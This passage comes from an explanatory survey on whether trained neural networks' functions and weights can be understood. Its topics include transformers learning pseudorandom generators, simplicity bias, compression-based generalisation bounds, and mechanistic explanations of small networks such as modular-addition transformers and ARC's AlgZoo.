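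Tao and colleagues also worked out much of the method the models had learned. With a = 5, c = 1 and m = 8, the sequence that starts at 0 repeats 0, 1, 6, 7, 4, 5, 2, 3. The last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1, and the last two digits repeat every four numbers. A model can therefore copy the last two digits from four steps back and compute only the remaining one. With m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head uses this method. Its accuracy jumps when the input reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 numbers and so on, which is when each longer repetition becomes available.

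*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies permuted congruential generators, which hide part of the internal state and scramble the rest before each output. Transformers with up to about 50 million weights learned to predict these generators for m up to 2²². To pass 90% accuracy, they needed about √m/2 numbers from a sequence, or 1,024 for the largest m. For m of 2²⁰ or more, training made almost no progress within its budget unless it began with weights trained on a smaller generator and examples from it. Published attacks on these generators require both m and a in advance, whereas the transformers had to infer a from the sequence.

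These results don't contradict the theorem about pseudorandom functions, because neither type of generator is meant for cryptography. The generators tested were also small. The NumPy software library's default version has a 128-bit state, and if the same pattern held, a model would need to see about 2⁶³ (nine billion billion) outputs before it could predict the next one. The experiments do show that gradient descent can find rules in data that look patternless, and that researchers can sometimes read those rules out of the network.

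### Keys, inverses and encodings

A function found by gradient descent can still be cryptographic, for several reasons. Learnability is a property of a class of functions and a source of data, and no single function is unlearnable. For example, a cipher with a fixed key forms a class with one member, and a program that ignores the data and always outputs that cipher learns it perfectly. The theorem about pseudorandom functions shows that a learner will fail when the key is picked at random and the learner gets information about it only from the function's outputs. It doesn't apply if the initial weights already depend on the key.

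Changing the distribution of the inputs can make a parity much easier to learn. Suppose each bit in the 3-bit parity problem is 0 three times out of four, instead of half the time. The label is then odd 37.5% of the time when a given relevant bit is 0 and 62.5% of the time when it is 1, while an irrelevant bit makes no difference. Each relevant bit is now correlated with the label on its own, so a few hundred examples are usually enough to find all three. Barak and colleagues list several papers which prove that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are suitably uneven.

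Training data may also contain the key. A language model could learn to carry out a cipher from worked examples that use many different keys and show every intermediate step, and it could memorise one particular key from leaked source code. Both are ordinary learning tasks, and Malach's theorem suggests that the first is feasible in principle. A network that learned both could compute a pseudorandom function, which an outsider could not learn from the network's outputs even though gradient descent had found it. The developer could look up the key in the training data, while someone examining the weights might or might not find it.

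A function can also be easy to learn but hard to invert. Factoring suggests this, but other candidates are much closer to what gradient descent is known to learn. Chen and colleagues describe earlier hardness proofs based on local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. One standard candidate computes each output bit by taking the parity of three input bits and flipping it if two others are both 1. The five input bits are chosen at random separately for each output bit. Cryptographers believe that for long inputs nobody can recover the input from the outputs in a reasonable time.

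Learning this function from examples of inputs and outputs is much easier. Each output bit agrees with a 3-bit parity three-quarters of the time, so learning it begins with a noisy sparse parity problem, which SGD solved for 50 bits. With 1,000 input bits, there are about 166 million 3-bit parities to consider for each output bit, compared with about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. If training succeeded at that size, the network's behaviour would be easy to predict, but finding an input that gives a particular output would still be infeasible, and no theorem about learnability rules out this combination.

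Finally, the argument is about functions and leaves open how the weights encode them. Experiments on learning with errors illustrate the difference between a function and its encoding. Each example consists of a random vector and its inner product with a secret vector, modulo q, plus a small error. A transformer learns to predict the product from the random vector, so what it learns depends on the secret. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) recovered secrets with 64 entries, each 0 or 1, with up to six 1s. There are only about 75 million such secrets with exactly six 1s, so a computer could also have tried them all. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) recovered secrets with more nonzero entries than earlier attacks of this type, but describes the attacks as still limited by how well models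 learn multiplication modulo q.

These attacks recover the secret by running the trained model on related inputs and comparing its predictions, rather than by reading its weights. *NoMod* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer linear models, because their fitted coefficients estimate the secret, while a transformer's weights don't correspond directly to the secret's entries. This makes linear models more convenient, but nobody has shown that the transformer's weights are hard to decode. In this case, researchers found it easier to extract the secret by querying the network than by reading its weights.

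Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, suggest how hard encodings could arise without a key or adversary. They treat the activity of a layer of neurons as a code for the input. A code that carries as much information as possible uses each neuron for many unrelated purposes, and they claim that for some tasks every polynomial-time method fails to decode the best such code in almost all cases. If training pushed networks towards optimal codes, even easily learned functions could end up in unreadable form.

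Their measurements suggest that training doesn't go that far. In an image network, the code was neither highly redundant nor as dense as possible, and it became more redundant when they trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Redundancy protects information against this noise. They also expect it to make a code easier to decode, but they didn't test whether people could interpret the more redundant networks better.

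## Simple Boolean functions and compressibility

Training data usually don't determine what a network should do on new inputs. Suppose the task is a function of seven bits, and the training set gives the answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit these answers, and most of them do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Yet when the task follows a simple rule, a network that could compute any of these functions tends to learn one that does much better than chance. One explanation is that networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions. If so, trained networks differ from arbitrary programs in the functions they compute, and this difference seems helpful because short descriptions are usually easier to study than long ones.

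### Functions from random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this preference in untrained networks. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. A list of 128 output bits, one for each combination of inputs, fully describes its behaviour, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

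Some functions appeared again and again in the ten billion draws, although there would almost certainly have been no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function makes up about 1% of all draws. If the law also holds for the rarest functions, probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because only about ten orders of magnitude can be observed directly with ten billion draws.

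Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how long a description each function needs using Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is related to the method behind ZIP files. It counts the new patterns that appear as you read the 128 output bits in order. A string such as 010101… has far fewer than a random string. All the common functions had low scores.

They explain this with a general bound on the probability that random weights compute a function f:

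P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have.

The reason is that a computer with enough time, given the network's design, could calculate the probability of every function and assign the shortest codes to the most likely ones. A function with probability 1/1,024 would get a code of about ten bits. The design and the code together describe the function completely, so if the design has a short description, every common function does too.

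This argument doesn't prove that a network has any bias, because a network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy the bound. The evidence for bias comes from the experiment. The bound also allows a simple function to be rare. For example, parities of many bits have short descriptions, but ordinary gradient descent almost never finds them.

### Varying the strength of the bias

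It is hard to tell from random weights alone whether simplicity bias makes trained networks work well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and the smooth activation function tanh, in which larger random starting weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with small and large starting weights until they made no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function.

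The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the data did no better than chance on any target.

A moderate change in the bias matters this much because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with description length K grows like 2^K. If the probability of each falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this in the networks with small starting weights. With a slightly weaker bias of 2^(−0.9K), a random network would be 256 times as likely to compute a function of 100 bits as one of 20 bits. In the networks with the largest starting weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function,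 but this wasn't enough to make up for the number of complex ones.

So even the stronger bias makes only individual complex functions rare, not complex functions as a group. The more training examples there are, the more closely the functions that fit them cluster around the target's complexity.

The same study compared training with a much cruder procedure, which draws random weights repeatedly and keeps only the networks that fit the data. The two procedures produced functions with similar distributions of complexity. Random sampling is therefore a possible starting point for the average-case analysis that circuit discovery lacks, because it describes mathematically which functions training tends to find, though not which weights training uses to compute them. It is only a first approximation, since Mingard and colleagues expect training to add further biases, especially in large models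 whose internal layers adapt to the data.

### What the complexity scores measure

A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of its shortest description. Apart from small constants, Lempel–Ziv complexity can only overestimate it, because a compressed file is one possible description among many. The overestimate can be very large. For example, a short program containing the key can reproduce the outputs of a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key on a million inputs, yet the Lempel–Ziv score of those outputs must be close to that of a random list. If it were noticeably lower, computing the score would be a fast way to distinguish the function from a random one, which pseudorandomness rules out.

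The score also depends on the order in which the seven inputs are listed, although a network with random weights treats all seven alike. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tried other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for each function and how often changing an input changes the output. All of them correlated with probability, but they detected different regularities.

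Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, argue that Lempel–Ziv-type measures mainly capture how often patterns repeat, much as entropy does, and miss the process that generated them. Their alternative is the Block Decomposition Method, which cuts a grid of bits into 4-by-4 blocks and looks up each block in a table. Researchers made the table by running huge numbers of tiny programs and recording how often each block came out. Blocks that many programs produce count as simple.

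They applied this score to small networks' weights, which could take only two values. Over 200 training runs for each design, the score generally followed the training error more closely than entropy did. The method is limited because such tables exist only for very small blocks and strings of up to 13 bits, and for large objects the score becomes much like entropy. The score also measures the encoding, so the result neither confirms nor refutes a bias towards simple functions.

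Mingard and colleagues also trained networks to classify images, using 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs, and again found that larger starting weights led to more errors. For the digits, they used another measure of complexity, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the images. A network that is simple by this measure can still need a very long description.

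The experiments therefore support a bias towards functions with visible regularities, such as repeated patterns or few boundaries. This is a narrower claim than a bias towards short programs, and a more useful one to a reader, because a pseudorandom function has a short program but no visible regularities.

### Guarantees from compression

Compression can provide a guarantee that a model will do well on new data. Suppose someone fixes a language for describing models before seeing any data, and training then produces a model that takes k bits to describe and makes no errors on m random examples. A model with a true error rate above ε passes all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are only 2^k possible descriptions, so the chance that any bad model passes is at most 2^k · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives, with probability at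 least 1 − δ:

error ≤ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, a model described in 1,000 bits has an error rate of at most 0.7%. For a network stored as a million 32-bit numbers, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 222, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A guarantee for a large network requires a description much shorter than its list of weights.

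A related bound used by Valle Pérez and colleagues replaces the description with the probability that random weights would fit the training data. They computed it for networks that sorted 10,000 images into two groups. For a convolutional network, a common type of image network, the bound on the error was 13.4% on images of digits, and the real error was 2.3%. This bound is equivalent to describing the 10,000 labels in roughly 2,000 bits. On photographs, the bound was 48.5% and the real error was 32%. The equivalent description is over 9,500 bits long, hardly shorter than the 10,000 bits needed to list the labels.

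Sample compression describes a model by a few of its training examples. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986. Suppose the model is a rectangle on a map, and points inside it have the label 1. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points labelled 1 are enough to draw a rectangle that labels every training point correctly. With 10,000 points there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose four, and the other 9,996 points test each choice. The same reasoning as before shows, with 99% confidence, that the error rate is at most 0.4%.

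Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every class with a finite VC dimension has such a scheme, and that the number of stored examples depends only on the dimension. So if a limited number of examples is enough to learn a class, a limited number can also summarise any training set for it, however large. The number in their proof grows exponentially with the VC dimension, and the proof doesn't show that the reconstruction is fast.

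Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) gave the first useful compression bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They restricted training to a small random subset of directions in the space of weights, so that a few numbers could describe the result. The compressed models wrote poor text. A follow-up by the same group, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, gave bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights by counting each word fragment, rather than each document, as an example. The newer guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it covers fresh continuations of the training texts, not entirely new texts.

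These guarantees hold whether or not anyone can read the description. The derivation only counts descriptions, so encrypting every k-bit description with a fixed cipher would not change the bound. As with PAC learning, the guarantees also allow errors on rare inputs.

### Short descriptions that explain little

An elementary cellular automaton is a good test of whether short means understandable. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a rule. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight bits specifies the whole rule. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models to predict how a row of 64 random cells would look after 48 steps. They used three rules:

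- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the pattern has merely shifted, and the models quickly learned to predict it.
- Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the other two cells is 1, but not both. The models made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces complicated patterns with some order in them. The models kept improving slowly as they trained for longer.

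The difference between the three functions comes from how much computation it takes to get from the description to the behaviour, and whether there are any shortcuts. Description length can't account for it, because all three descriptions are equally short.

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this computation called logical depth. An object is deep if the shortest and nearly shortest programs that produce it all take a long time to run. Perfect play in chess is probably an example. A program that searches every possible game under the rules is short, but no computer could finish running it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, is a milder case. As Finzi and colleagues point out, its rules and training method are simple to describe, yet the trained network stores megabytes of information about the game. Someone could recreate those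 megabytes from the short description, but only by repeating thousands of hours of computation on specialised processors, which would produce the same unexplained weights.

Depth doesn't measure intelligibility either, since a pseudorandom function has a short program that runs quickly.

Even if a short description would help, there may be no way to find it, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program could. One could extend it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest description is longer than a billion bits. The extended program would itself be a description of that string, and it would be much shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

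Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit in 1974. For any fixed system of mathematical axioms, there is some length L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string needs a description longer than L bits. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So although a shorter description proves that a network is compressible, nobody can prove that a given large network can't be described in, say, a million bits.

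More modest kinds of compression are computable but can still be hard. *Computational Complexity of Detecting Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, they can be merged. For example, 2·tanh(3x) + 5·tanh(3x) equals 7·tanh(3x). The paper gives a fast algorithm that uses such steps to reduce a network to the smallest one that computes exactly the same function.

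Training almost never makes two weights exactly equal, so in practice it matters more whether a network is close to a compressible one. For instance, 2·tanh(3.01x) + 5·tanh(2.99x) can be compressed to 7·tanh(3x) if each incoming weight may move by 0.01. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether small changes like this can reduce a network to a given number of neurons is NP-complete. The hard part is sorting many neurons into as few groups of near-duplicates as possible. As with circuit discovery, this is a worst-case result, and a fast method that gives up some compression may do well on trained networks.

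### Structure visible to a limited observer

Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited time, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". For a random source of data X, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

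length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to record the data using the model. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure the observer can find, while time-bounded entropy is meant to capture whatever looks random to that observer.

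A pseudorandom generator that stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits shows how this differs from older measures. The output's Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum and its epiplexity is close to constant, so the output is almost pure noise to them.

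This holds only if the seed is random and unknown, because a program that contains a fixed seed can predict every bit. The same condition applies to the limits on learning pseudorandom functions.

The table compares the measures on a pseudorandom function with a short key.

| Measure | What it counts | Score for the pseudorandom function |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | bits in the shortest program, however slow | low |
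| Lempel–Ziv complexity | new patterns in a list of outputs | near the maximum |
| Logical depth | running time of the shortest programs | low |
| Epiplexity | bits in the best fast model | near zero if the key is random and unknown |
| Time-bounded entropy | bits that fast models cannot predict | near the maximum if the key is random and unknown |

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simpler method adds up the differences between the error during training and the final error. If a model trains on 100 million word fragments and its error averages half a bit per fragment above the final value, the estimate is 50 million bits, or about six megabytes. The estimate is zero for a network that learns nothing and close to zero for one that learns everything immediately.

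This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A second method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to transmit those data. It gives a valid code for the student but is typically two to ten times slower. The first method's estimates are usually several times larger, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that training networks directly on epiplexity would require a signal that takes little compute to get for each batch of data, and that neither method naturally gives one.

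Finzi and colleagues' estimates of epiplexity for real datasets are also far higher than their theory establishes. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they prove is only logarithmic in the data's size.

The second method records how to repeat a network's training, which takes far fewer bits than listing its weights. In this sense the training history is a compressed form of the network. But running the code only reproduces the weights, and someone trying to understand the network would still have to work out what they do.

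A high epiplexity also doesn't mean that a network is easy to read. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final position. Given enough computation, putting the moves after the position led to higher epiplexity. They suggest that reconstructing the moves from the position forces a model to learn more about the board. If so, its weights contain more structure worth finding, but a reader also has more to work through.

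### What a simplicity bias leaves possible

A bias towards visible regularities makes training unlikely to find a random-looking function when the data follow a simple rule. It doesn't rule out functions that are easy to describe but hard to answer questions about. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on eight steps of rule 30, which is not a cryptographic function but which researchers believe is hard to run backwards. The models learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible, but they never reached the theoretical optimum when predicting the starting row from the final row. This seems to be another function that is easy to learn but hard to invert.

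Simplicity bias may not exclude rare exceptions either. Suppose a network has 100 input bits and favours functions exactly in proportion to 2^(−K). Changing a simple rule's answer on a single input makes the function about 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, because it takes about 100 bits to specify the input. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ such altered functions, one for each input, so together they are about as likely as the rule itself, and the training data would practically never reveal the exception. This calculation assumes that the bias keeps this exact form for 100-bit functions, which nobody has measured. Singling out one input may be much harder for real networks.

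A bias towards simple functions also does not guarantee a simple encoding, as the acquaintance network illustrates. Some evidence suggests that trained networks have compressible weights as well. The preprint version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard et al., 2023) cites work showing that networks can perform equally well after researchers remove more than 90% of their weights. But the remaining weights may still be far too many for anyone to follow.

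The simplest solution that fits the data may also be the wrong one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, discuss this using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. In this theory a solution counts as simple if a large region of nearby weights performs about equally well, and a number called the local learning coefficient, λ, is then low. With n examples, Bayesian inference approximately prefers the solution with the lowest value of

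n × (average error) + λ × ln n

Suppose an unwanted solution has an average error 0.001 higher than the intended one, but its λ is lower by 10. By this formula, Bayesian inference favors the unwanted solution until there are about 117,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simpler solution could be a misaligned one, since human values are complicated and a rough substitute for them may be much simpler. The formula describes Bayesian inference with many examples, and it remains a hypothesis that gradient descent makes the same trade-off.

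## Small trained networks that researchers have tried to explain in full

A network that computes a simple function can still have weights that are hard to read, and the results on learnability and simplicity bias don't establish how often training produces such weights. Researchers can investigate this by training small networks on simple tasks and trying to explain everything the networks do. The best-known attempt concerns addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

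### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It has four attention heads, which combine information from the two inputs, followed by 512 ReLU neurons. The network has more than 220,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

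The finished network treats numbers as angles, much like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 8 is at 240°. Turning through both angles gives 510°, which is the same direction as 150°, or 5 o'clock. This is the right answer modulo 12, because 9 + 8 = 17 leaves a remainder of 5. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't just add the angles. It uses two identities instead:

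cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The cosines of 270° and 240° are 0 and −0.5, and their sines are −1 and −0.87. The identities then give:

cos(x + y) = 0 × (−0.5) − (−1) × (−0.87) = −0.87

sin(x + y) = (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.87) = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 150°. A third identity of the same kind uses them to give each possible answer a score, equal to the cosine of the angle between 150° and that answer's place on the clock. The score is 1 for 5, 0.87 for 4 and 6, and −1 for 11.

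If the 113 numbers were on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions apart, out of 113. On the first circle, eight steps cover 112 positions, one short of a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. But if all five circles count equally, that answer's total is only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

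Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A sum of cosines at the five spacings explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula that uses only one spacing explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, by only 3%. Removing any of the five spacings from the outputs raised the loss a lot, whereas removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. The account is still approximate, because the neuron formulas come from fitting curves to the neurons' activity and the other 79 neurons fit less well.

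How readable the network was depended on its training. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circle method, while its loss on the test pairs hardly changed. Someone inspecting the network during this stage would have found a mixture of the two solutions. It then lost the memorised solution, and test accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. This last stage depended on weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking all the weights during training. Without it or something similar, the networks never learned to generalise from this amount of data.

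### Rival accounts of the same task

A small change to a network can change the method it learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed at a constant, both trained to add modulo 59. The standard one learned the method described above, named Clock in the paper. The other learned a method named Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle.

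On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 8 lies in the direction 255°. Doubling this gives 510°, so the answer is again 5. The midpoint between 2 and 3 lies opposite, at 75°, and these numbers also add up to 5. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, whereas Clock requires multiplication. Pizza struggles with opposite pairs such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The network compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

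The two methods give different output scores, because in Pizza the scores shrink as the two inputs move further apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula, though wrong for this network, still explained 75%. Other networks used both methods at once, or arranged the numbers along lines and more complicated curves.

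McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 4 when divided by 7 and 6 when divided by 13 is 32. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each group of neurons can still narrow the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several groups together leave only one candidate. By their formula, six random spacings for 113 have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.6 over every wrong one, out of a maximum score of 6. Needing only about six is consistent with the handful of spacings that transformers use.

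Whether this makes the two methods the same depends on how much detail an explanation should include. The shared description covers many more networks, but on its own it doesn't predict that Pizza does worse on opposite pairs.

Researchers have had less success extending the circle method to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a generalisation that also covers networks trained to combine reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later refuted this generalisation by finding a different mechanism in networks trained in the same way on reorderings. The evidence for circles in modular addition itself is broader. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) described a simpler network whose periodic weights one can work out on paper, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion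 Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates images.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The episode with the reorderings shows why a stricter test than good fit would help in judging explanations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should give a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the real one.

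Their networks take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these one-layer transformers, which have attention but no separate layer of neurons, to an average accuracy of 99.92%. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it would get, then copies what it attends to into the output. With inputs 10, 20, 30 and 31, for instance, 31 gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets most of the rest.

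The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A much shorter one relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the network is right on an input, it is enough to check sequences that contain only the input's largest number, its last number and one of the others. For 12, 50, 31, 20, these are the sequences made from 50, 20 and 12 and those made from 50, 20 and 31. Still shorter proofs treat many small numbers together, using the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Each proof must assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained.

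| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding a network improves a proof about it. The proof often needs the lowest possible sum of two quantities that share an input. Minimising them separately is fast, but the shared input can then take a different value in each, which makes the result too low. If the second quantity depends almost entirely on the shared input, one can add its average for each value of that input to the first quantity and minimise only the small remainder separately. Using this fact about the network doubles the guarantee with little extra computation.

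Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. But they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying. The network passes 64 different numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions and still keeps them apart, and they found no way to prove this with less computation than multiplying out the matrices. They connect this to not knowing how the weights keep the numbers apart.

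Small errors caused a more general problem. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each close to a simple one. The leftover errors barely affect the real network, but without an account of how they interact, a proof has to assume that they reinforce one another, which makes its guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. If so, a network could be reliable for reasons that nobody can state briefly, even though its main mechanism is easy to understand. The researchers suggest replacing guarantees with estimates that assume typical errors, which is close to what ARC's mechanistic estimates do.

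Ordinary testing also measures accuracy better than the shorter proofs do. A few thousand random inputs would show that these networks are right more than 99% of the time, though without a guarantee. Later work has treated the proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced the explanation. It cites further studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

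### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after reading it.

The smallest network reads two numbers and has two neurons and ten weights. ARC built an idealised version by hand that shows its method more clearly. After reading 3 and then 5, the first neuron holds 5 − 3 = 2 and the second holds 0. After 5 and then 3, the first holds 0 and the second holds 2. The active neuron therefore shows which number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but two pairs of its coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, so it gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. ARC could deduce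 this error rate from the weights in a few steps, whereas measuring it would take tens of thousands of test runs.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting bits of surprise. Each fact about the weights that has to be checked adds to the total, as does any remaining surprise about the accuracy. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The explanation of the ten-weight network uses 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits as well. A list of every case a larger network could encounter would fail this test, because it would be far longer than the list of weights.

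| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | How much ARC understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | all of it |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less all of it |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | parts of it |

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out approximately what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others track the largest number with one particular recent number left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC has no comparable account of them. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons that is more accurate than the trained one, but this did not explain how the trained network solves the task, because ARC has not managed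 to match most of its neurons to neurons in the hand-built network.

ARC has publicly challenged researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC would regard success as a major research breakthrough.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Researchers have an account of a network with more than 220,000 weights but haven't fully explained one with 432. Part of the reason is that ARC sets a higher standard. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by running the modified network rather than deducing its accuracy from the weights. The tasks probably matter too. Modular addition is so regular that five spacings describe hundreds of neurons, while each neuron in the smaller network seems to need its own explanation.

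### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also change the training to make the network easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. They looked for the parts, or circuit, that each model needed for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They tested a candidate circuit by freezing every part outside it at that part's average activity.

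Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes (neurons or similar small parts) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the value of the second.

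Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted behaviour on inputs outside the original task, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit on that task.

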